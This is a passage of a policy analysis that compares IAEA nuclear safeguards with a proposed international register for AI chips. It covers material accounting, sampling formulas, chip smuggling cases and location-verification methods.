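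The problem grows with the size of the plant. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore can't rely on the annual balance and need more frequent checks, cameras and instruments that run continuously.

The timeliness goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, pessimistically assuming it had already built and tested everything else. This takes one to three months for used fuel and three to twelve for low-enriched uranium. But the IAEA estimates only seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, so a state could finish the parts well before a monthly check. In that case, inspections do more to make later discovery likely than to leave time to intervene.

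An AI treaty would need equivalents of both numbers. By the earlier arithmetic on the proposed limits, about 120 H100s could reach MIRI's banned level of training in 100 days, so 120 chips might serve as a significant quantity and 100 days as the outer limit for detection. But 12,000 H100s could do the same work in a day, too quickly for any schedule of visits to catch. The nuclear figures also rest on physics and have stayed the same for decades, while the chip figures would depend on a political choice of threshold and would shrink as training methods improved.

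### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT, and throughout the 1980s IAEA inspectors found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre they already visited regularly. The accounts had been largely accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had declared.

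In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, such as wiping surfaces with clean cloths during inspections and analysing the dust. Laboratories can determine the isotopes in single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, so inspectors can find out what material people handled in a room even after it is gone. Other measures needed new legal authority, which came with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Each state decides whether to add a version of it to its safeguards agreement.

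Under the protocol, a state declares not only its nuclear material but also its nuclear research, every building on its nuclear sites and the factories that make specialised equipment. It has 180 days to make the first declaration, which it then updates every year, and it reports exports of specialised equipment every quarter. Inspectors can use this information to check whether the parts of a country's programme are consistent with each other, for example whether a factory is making more centrifuge parts than the declared enrichment plants could use.

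The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places they could not enter on a routine inspection. They can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for another check. They can also ask to visit other places to settle a question about the state's declaration.

Inspectors need a reason for each visit away from a nuclear site and may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they have no general right to search the country. The state can insist on "managed access", which lets it protect commercial and security secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. If it can't let them into a place away from its nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

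If a state has not accepted the protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that its *declared* material remained in peaceful use. In 2024, 31 states with an agreement but no protocol received that conclusion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency can reach a "broader conclusion" for states that have accepted the protocol, that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It drew this conclusion for 75 states in 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, the European Union noted.

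A chip agency with a perfect register but no power to look beyond it could draw conclusions only about the registered chips. Iraq's example also suggests that the founders should give the agency power to look for undeclared sites from the start. The IAEA had clear evidence of this gap in 1991 but took six years to agree on a model protocol to address it. At the end of 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force.

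### Krawec's mapping of 24 tools

Arguments about an "IAEA for AI" usually concern the whole institution. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead takes apart the toolkit that the agency uses to evaluate states. She lists 24 tools, sorts them by where the information comes from (the state, the agency's own fieldwork or outside sources) and looks for an equivalent of each for AI models and for compute. She then judges the feasibility of each equivalent by asking:

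- how complex it would be technically
- whether one country or organisation could set it up alone
- who would be willing and able to do so
- whether it would take about a year or much longer

She discusses three tools in detail, and they receive three different ratings.

The IAEA's database of public information rates high. Its software searches for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility, and an AI model ranks the item's relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. Krawec proposes a public version for AI that would also cover patents and shipments of computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it with enough funding, without permission from a government or a company.

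Voluntary reporting rates medium. Some states send the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI companies already do something similar when they publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests they add summaries of the compute they use, reports of misuse and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. Such reporting depends on companies choosing to disclose, though she thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them.

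For AI, a physical inventory listing would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but sees little prospect of it soon, because it needs a central body with the power to compel companies to report.

Designers of a treaty agency could easily misread these ratings, which mainly measure how soon someone could start and so mark down any tool that needs a treaty. If the treaty already existed, the hardware inventory would be among the agency's easiest tasks, since data centre operators already need to know what equipment they own. The public database would still be useful, but it would be the weakest evidence of the three, because a government hiding chips would try to keep them out of the news. Krawec herself expects its coverage to be incomplete.

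The study also can't show how well any of the tools would work, because each rating is one analyst's judgement about how a tool might transfer, not the result of a trial. To test whether a hardware inventory would expose cheating, researchers would have to hide some chips in a real data centre and send in inspectors who did not know how many were missing. The mapping does show that much of the IAEA's work, including declarations, inventories and the comparison of independent sources, doesn't depend on radioactivity. An AI treaty agency could copy those parts without solving any new problem in physics.

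*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include counters inside each chip that would securely record how much calculation it had done. The paper cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough, but inspectors would not need them simply to count chips.

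### Where chips are easier to track than plutonium, and where they are harder

Chips suit this kind of accounting better than most nuclear material does. They are whole objects that can carry serial numbers, so a chip account would resemble the account for the store of fuel assemblies, where the balance should be exactly zero. Nuclear material also changes with use. A reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium, so inspectors have to calculate part of what should be there. A chip in a data centre stays the same chip until it breaks or someone removes it.

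Inspectors would not have to examine every chip either. A state could hide a theft from the IAEA by putting dummy fuel in place of the real thing, and a chip owner could fill empty slots with dummies in the same way. The IAEA uses a formula to decide how many items to test:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of fakes a cheat would need, and β is the chance that inspectors are willing to accept of missing every one. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner has removed 120, and accept a 10 percent chance of missing the fakes:

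n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/120)) ≈ 1,900 chips

Random tests on fewer than 2 percent of the chips would therefore be enough. If the owner had removed only 16 chips, the number in MIRI's monitoring limit, inspectors would have to test about 13,400, or seven times as many. Both figures assume that the test detects every fake. Reading labels would not meet that standard, because anyone can copy one.

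Chips are not radioactive, which is a serious handicap for inspectors. IAEA inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium through the wall of a container, and detectors at a doorway can register material as it passes. Inspectors have no equivalent way to detect a chip that its owner has switched off and put in a box. A chip also would not leave behind anything like the uranium dust that inspectors can find in an emptied room. Running chips draw power and give off heat, but other computers do too.

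Turning nuclear material into a bomb also takes more work than misusing AI chips, whose owner only has to load different software. Low-enriched uranium is useless in a bomb until someone enriches it further, and plutonium in used fuel has to go through a reprocessing plant. These steps take time and need equipment that inspectors can look for.

The IAEA deals with governments, which license nuclear plants and keep national accounts of nuclear material. Most governments have no such records for AI chips, and many chips belong to private cloud companies that rent them out by the hour. Each state would first have to pass a law requiring companies to report their chips, and then find staff who could check the reports.

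Chips lose most of their value within years, while half of any stock of plutonium-239 will still exist in 24,000 years. This helps an agency because a secret hoard of chips becomes less useful compared with new hardware. But owners would also constantly be scrapping chips by the thousand, which creates a problem the IAEA already faces with nuclear waste. An operator can steal material and write it off as waste, and the account still balances if nobody verifies the write-off. Inspectors would need to watch owners destroy old chips, or at least examine the remains.

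### The dispute over the analogy

Krawec cites several critics of the nuclear comparison. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI, and Ian Stewart doubted in 2023 that the IAEA was the best model for regulating it. She says critics usually object that the two fields differ in their technology, in how far anyone could enforce the rules and in the role of states. She replies that critics generally make these objections about the IAEA as a whole, and that the objections may not apply to each of its tools.

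That answer works better against some objections than others. For example, the objection that AI is mostly software would defeat a plan to account for models as the IAEA accounts for uranium, but it is much weaker against a register of chips.

The IAEA does least in the countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and their agreements with the agency are voluntary. They offer a list of civilian facilities, and the agency inspects some of them. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, expects new reactors in the nuclear-weapon states to add little to the IAEA's workload, because the agency has less responsibility there. The IAEA's record therefore shows that many countries will accept full accounting of their nuclear material, but not that a superpower will. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow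 and the Chemical Weapons Convention are better precedents for that.

Critics could also object that AI develops quickly. The IAEA has had decades to learn how to inspect ordinary reactors, and Findlay thinks it may need new accounting methods even for some of the small reactors that companies now want to build. The agency is working with industry so that designers plan for inspection from the start, Xinhua reports. Chipmakers could do the same by building a secure identity into each chip. They release new designs every year or two, so a change could reach most new chips much sooner than a new type of reactor could replace the old ones.

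The IAEA seals containers so that inspectors can tell if someone has opened them, not to make opening them physically impossible. Ansari argues that AI hardware should likewise aim to reveal tampering rather than prevent it absolutely, and that people who doubt any monitoring could withstand a determined government are applying the wrong standard. Aiming to reveal tampering is reasonable if inspectors visit often enough to see the evidence and governments are prepared to act on it.

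Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the comparison with nuclear arms control "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers tested ways to think about what inspectors can observe and how much uncertainty a government can live with. But some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side could already destroy the other and neither expected that to change. If a country believes that a lead in AI could give it a lasting monopoly, it has much less reason to accept limits, or even to let its rival see how far ahead it is, however good the inspections are.

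Daley also argues that assurance and secrecy conflict more in AI than the nuclear precedent suggests. Access that shows a rival is keeping its promises may also expose its secrets, and better analytical tools let inspectors infer more from the same records. If the parties hide more, the remaining doubt gives domestic opponents a reason to demand more access. Even a simple count of chips would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is.

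No technical standard can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and, as Daley points out, neither came from the seismologists. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground.

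## Registering chips from the factory to the data centre

How much doubt a chip treaty leaves would depend first on its chip register, which records each covered chip's identity, owner, location and transfers. The register is easiest to keep at the start of a chip's life, when a handful of companies handle nearly every chip, and becomes harder to keep after the first sale.

No proposal sets out every entry in such a register. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest factory inspections, customs data and bank reports of unusual purchases. The table combines these ideas and extends them to resale and scrapping.

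| Step | Who reports | Record | What the agency compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The chip factory, usually TSMC's | Wafers started, good processors, rejects | The designer's orders and the factory's past reject rates |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each customer | Stacks the packaging plant received and used |
| Packaging | The packaging plant, usually TSMC's | A finished chip with its own identity | Processors and memory stacks that went in |
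| Sale | The chip designer and the buyer | Serial numbers, buyer, intended site | Company accounts, payments, the buyer's power supply |
| Shipping | Exporter, importer and both customs services | Serial numbers, route, dates | The other country's customs records |
| Installation | The data centre operator | Building, rack and date | Inspectors' own count |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner and site | The other party's report, second-hand listings |
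| Destruction | The owner | Serial numbers and date | The remains, or an inspector who watched |

### The control points

An AI chip starts as one of several dozen identical processors on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. The factory tests them all and discards the failures, so it could hide good processors among the rejects, much as a nuclear plant could write off stolen material as waste. Inspectors would need to see the test results and watch the factory destroy the rejects. They would also have reason to ask questions if the reject rate rose suddenly.

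Memory makers' figures provide an independent check on how many chips a packaging plant produces. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a plant that receives five million stacks can make at most a million H100s. If it reports 900,000, it should be able to show inspectors the remaining 500,000 stacks or explain what happened to them. The calculation is harder in practice because newer chips use more stacks and one plant may package several models. But to hide chips by underreporting output, a Taiwanese packaging plant and a South Korean or American memory maker would have to falsify their figures together.

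Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that frontier chips use, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative with comparable scale or yield. Packaging is the natural stage to open a chip's entry in the register, since no complete AI chip exists before it and the chips go to many different places soon afterwards.

With a list of every extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine that ASML has delivered, inspectors would know which factories to visit and could narrow down where an undeclared factory might be. Tracking the machines would not help them count AI chips, because the same machines also print processors for phones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. They expect secret factories to become feasible if simpler chips become good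 enough for a forbidden training run, and they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

Ansari warns that the period when so few companies control production is coming to an end, possibly before engineers finish the on-chip monitoring features that would be most useful for a treaty. That is a good reason to start a simple register early, while there are few companies to persuade.

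### After the first sale

A chip register would have to cover server assemblers and warehouses as well as data centres. Nvidia often sells to assemblers rather than to the companies that will run the servers, and chips can then spend weeks or months in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents but guesses that only 16 million were running, assuming that installation takes three months. On that assumption, a register of data centres alone would have missed a fifth of the world's AI compute.

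American export controls show what can go wrong at this stage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023. Ansari points out that the controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the resulting smuggling cases, which point to weaknesses at almost every later step in the register.

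In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that the scheme involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors say the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A register that required buyers to name the building where they would install their chips could have exposed this before delivery, because inspectors could have compared the order with the building's size and power supply.

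Customs records offer another check, since every legal shipment should appear in two countries' figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different valuations or goods that pass through a third port, so the gap is grounds for investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. If customs officers recorded serial numbers as well as dollar values, they could identify which chips were missing from each country's records.

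The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a material balance in miniature. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to some 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

Nobody has shown that these chips went to China. Some could have been in storage, and the range in Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. An agency with access to the company's sites and warehouses could have settled the question by counting the chips there.

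Inspectors would have to read an identity from the chip itself rather than just count labels, and preferably arrive without giving the owner time to prepare. *Written Testimony*, which Allen submitted to the US House science committee, cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news site. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Nvidia also inspects some large orders itself. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

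The second-hand market is the least visible part of the chain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Reselling these chips is legal inside China.

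Given this, MIRI's draft treaty looks too lax about loose chips. States need only make "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone assembles a new cluster. *If Anyone Builds It* defends this by arguing that few loose chips would be left once states had catalogued their clusters, and that whistleblowers would help to find the rest. But some of the sellers journalists found in China handled only dozens of chips a month. A buyer could collect 120 from several of them, enough to reach MIRI's banned level of training in 100 days. Registering every sale, which *If Anyone Builds It* mentions as a stricter option, would close this gap.

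### How many chips get away

The alleged chip diversions in Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that, and no court has established either amount. A plea deal supports the figure in a far smaller case, which involved 1,776 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates the true total in two ways. The first starts from the known cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales them up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the amount each might sell and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a vendor, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

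The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates are a reasonable starting point, but chips may be easier or harder to trace than money.

Even so, 660,000 is about 3 percent of the compute the world's chipmakers had sold by then. The controls had the force of law, and prosecutors brought cases under them, though slowly. American officials had stopped shipments to Supermicro's alleged front company long before the indictment made the accusations public. The United States already checks arms exports more thoroughly. According to Wasil and colleagues, its Blue Lantern programme lets officials check a buyer before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

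A treaty register might lose track of fewer chips than export controls have. Chinese firms buy smuggled chips because they can't get enough legal ones, and China's government has no duty to help the United States find them. If both countries joined a treaty, Chinese companies could own chips openly, and their government would have promised to report them. The worrying case would be a government that organised the smuggling itself. It is hard to judge from the record of private smuggling how well inspectors would do against a government.

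### Declaring the chips already sold

Factory records can't cover chips that left the factory before the register existed. States would have to declare those chips, and the notes to MIRI's draft describe ways a government could find them in its own country. The government could require owners to report any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, examine distributors' sales records, and interview technicians who build data centres. Police could investigate owners they suspected of hiding chips. The agency's inspectors would oversee the work.

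The draft would also have states gather their chips into monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, as long as their owners accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. If Anyone Builds It considers gathering chips this way the only feasible option short of destroying them, because the security features on current chips are too weak for remote monitoring to be reliable.

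A university with 20 H100s could probably accept the arrangement, but an army or a hospital with sensitive data might not. Gathered chips are also easier to destroy if a state persistently breaks the treaty. The notes list this as an advantage, but a government that doubted its rivals' intentions would see it as a reason to keep its chips spread out.

Gathering the chips would also take time. Inspectors could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but the receiving sites might need new buildings and more power. The notes suggest staggering the deadlines, so that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The drawback, also given in the notes, is that a state would have longer to hide its smaller clusters. An agency that only tracked chips could reduce this problem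 by requiring every owner, whatever the size of its cluster, to file a list of its chips by the first deadline and leaving any moves until later. If a chip disappeared in the meantime, the owner's remaining stock would no longer match its list.

Negotiators would also have to decide who files the declaration. A chip's owner, the operator of the building and the customer renting the computing power may be different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre. The simplest rule would be for the building's operator to declare every chip inside it and for each chip's owner to confirm the entry, so that two companies would have to give the same answer.

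### A balance for the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million had been traced to an owning company and 4.5 million had not. Although they call these "chips", the figure measures computing power in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is probably lower. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's chips had the power of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25 percent of the world's total. This implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, in line with Epoch AI's sales estimate. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, had about 520,000 processors at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI rates at 852,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 12 million physical chips, though the world's stock includes many slower models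 than CoreWeave's.

Epoch AI's figures for individual companies also suggest who owns the 15.7 million. Seven American companies account for almost exactly that amount:

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | about 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese customers, not counting smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
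| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

Declarations from seven companies could therefore cover more than three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The last group of owners would take much more work to cover. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects that governments outside the United States have promoted, and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. There is nothing suspicious about most of this compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The smuggled chips are probably in this group too, because Epoch AI assumes that the largest companies received what Nvidia sold them. Its central estimate for smuggling, 660,000, would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million.

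Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. In a separate project, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 3 million of the 20.2 million, or 15 percent.

A small percentage error in a register this size would matter a great deal:

20.2 million × 1% = 202,000 H100-equivalents

A register that was 99 percent complete could still miss enough chips to break any of the proposed treaties. Divided into groups of 120, the missing chips could form almost 1,700 secret clusters, each large enough to break MIRI's ban. Working together at half their rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 83 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, in 58 days.

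Depending on the chip model, the gap could consist of some 640,000 of Nvidia's older A100s or only about 88,000 of Google's recent processors. Because the treaty limits computing power, the agency would have to record the rating of the chips its inspectors count as well as their number.

The agency would also have to decide how to rate chips' performance. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers if the chips support that format, while MIRI's draft defines an H100-equivalent by speed on 16-bit numbers. The two methods agree for an H100 but may not for another maker's design, so an owner close to the limit would care which one the agency used.

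Nobody outside the industry could detect a 1 percent gap from public data. Epoch AI infers most of its totals from company revenue, average prices and analysts' estimates. Its estimate for Google's own processors ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread seven times the size of the 1 percent gap. Factories would have to supply serial numbers to make a balance that precise possible.

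The totals are also nearly a year old, and the stock has grown very quickly since. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total for the main suppliers, which implies about 4.52 million altogether. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 1.26-fold a quarter. If that pace held for the first three quarters of 2026, sales were:

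4.52 million × (1.26 + 1.58 + 1.99) ≈ 22 million H100-equivalents

That would bring the total sold by the end of September 2026 to about 42 million, and a 1 percent gap to about 420,000. The projection is rough, but one supplier's results support it. Google's shipments were 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's processors, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the same growth rate would give.

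On these figures, chipmakers sold more than half of all existing AI compute within nine months. If TSMC and its customers had begun recording every chip at the start of 2026, their register would already cover most of that compute. Each year of delay adds to the number of chips that governments would later have to find and declare.

### Pax Silica and the Panama project

The closest thing to an international effort on chip supply is Pax Silica, which the United States founded in December 2025. Its founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, promotes economic alliances and "trusted technology". By June 2026 the group included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus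 the European Union and Taiwan. The group therefore formally includes nearly every government with a control point on its territory.

Its membership is strong, but its commitments are much weaker. Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding and unfocused. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists their subjects as innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. None of them is specifically about registering chips. The declaration also imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). South Korea and Japan signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not.

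One Pax Silica project resembles part of a register. In August 2026 the US State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to rate their risk, and speed qualifying cargo through customs. The department offered up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries, though the public listing put the programme's estimated total funding at zero. Applicants had eight days to apply. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the money or started work.

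If the system worked, it could supply the register's shipping entries. But faster clearance mainly attracts honest shippers, and smugglers would have good reason to send their chips another way. Panama is also an unlikely place to find them. Epoch AI finds that most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia, and Malaysia, where the trade figures look most suspicious, was not on The National's list of members. A cargo system can also establish only that a box arrived, and the doubts in the Megaspeed case concern what happened after the chips cleared customs.

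Politics may limit the group's usefulness to a treaty even more. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, though it refers to economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. If Pax Silica governments built a chip register, Beijing would probably regard it as another export control. These governments could still do the technical work, such as agreeing on a format for serial numbers, and hand it to a treaty agency later.

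### Chips that China makes itself

TSMC, Nvidia and the foreign memory makers could not register chips that Chinese companies design and make in China. Chinese manufacturers have produced advanced processors without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines by using older lithography equipment more intensively. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture among the ways a state could evade checks on customs data, since that data omits chips that never cross a border.

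Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the main suppliers' total. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

But training on about 120,000 H100s for 100 days could break even the most permissive of the proposed training bans, and Huawei shipped chips with more than that much rated computing power in a single quarter. Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest, but a government could compensate by using more of them or training for longer.

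The blind spot is larger still across all of China's AI chips. Chinese customers held 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About 400,000 of these were bought officially from Nvidia, and most of the rest came from Huawei. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million. A register that relied only on Western suppliers' sales records would therefore correctly list less than a quarter of China's AI compute, or slightly more with the chips China bought legally from AMD. It would miss Huawei's chips and list the smuggled ones under the wrong owner or country.

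Chinese production's reliance on foreign memory gives outsiders some influence over it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. If Huawei bought from the three established makers, the agency could use their delivery records to calculate the maximum number of chips Huawei could build with that memory. That figure would already be unreliable if Huawei had stockpiled memory stacks earlier, and it would stop being useful once Chinese companies could make enough memory themselves.

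A complete register therefore needs inspectors in Chinese chip factories, with the same access to wafer counts, reject rates and packaging lines as in Taiwan. Only the Chinese government can grant that access, and doing so would reveal how many good chips its factories produce, which would also help the United States judge how well its export controls are working. China would have little reason to agree unless the treaty eased those controls or opened American chip stocks to the same inspection. Opening American stocks might appeal to China because it would have much more to inspect than to show. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

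## Checking where registered chips are and what they are used for

For as long as a registered chip works, the agency has to confirm that it is still in the building listed in the register and that nobody is using it for forbidden training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors could start visiting data centres right away to count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, chips could prove their location over a network, which would require less access to the building but better security than current chips have.

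### Timing a chip's reply

The remote check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has four steps:

1. The chipmaker stores a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, in the hardware and gives the agency a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has never used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the result back.
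4. The server checks the signature with the public key and records how long the reply took.

The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance from the server, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t is the time for the round trip. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

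Real replies take longer than this minimum because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Malaysia to forward each challenge to a chip in China, but forwarding takes time, so the reply would arrive late. To fool the server, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and put it in the decoy. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem, and MIRI notes that chipmakers did not design current chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker.

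The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that software would still be a cheap and powerful deterrent, because anyone smuggling enough chips to fill a data centre would have to fake thousands of locations. This is persuasive in the case of smugglers but less convincing for governments, which could afford a laboratory for extracting keys. Someone who found a flaw in the software might also be able to exploit it on every chip at once.

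A chip that is switched off cannot reply to a remote check, so the agency would need to count any chip that stops replying as missing until an inspector has seen it. Remote checks could reduce the number of inspection visits but couldn't replace them.

Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects it to identify the country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds, so the server would have to be nearby and the chip would have to answer almost instantly. A treaty agency would also want measurements from trials where the owner tried to cheat.

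A location check that only identifies the country is enough for export controls, which mainly depend on where a chip ends up. It is much less useful for a treaty, because a state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same city and they would still pass.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that data centre operators install on their servers to monitor the health, identity and location of their chips. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the world's physical AI chips, if there were roughly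 12 million at the end of 2025.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Smaller neoclouds in Asia appear in many of the smuggling cases. Nvidia will also keep sending staff to check that chips are where they should be. It did not give a start date for the requirement or list the chip models covered.

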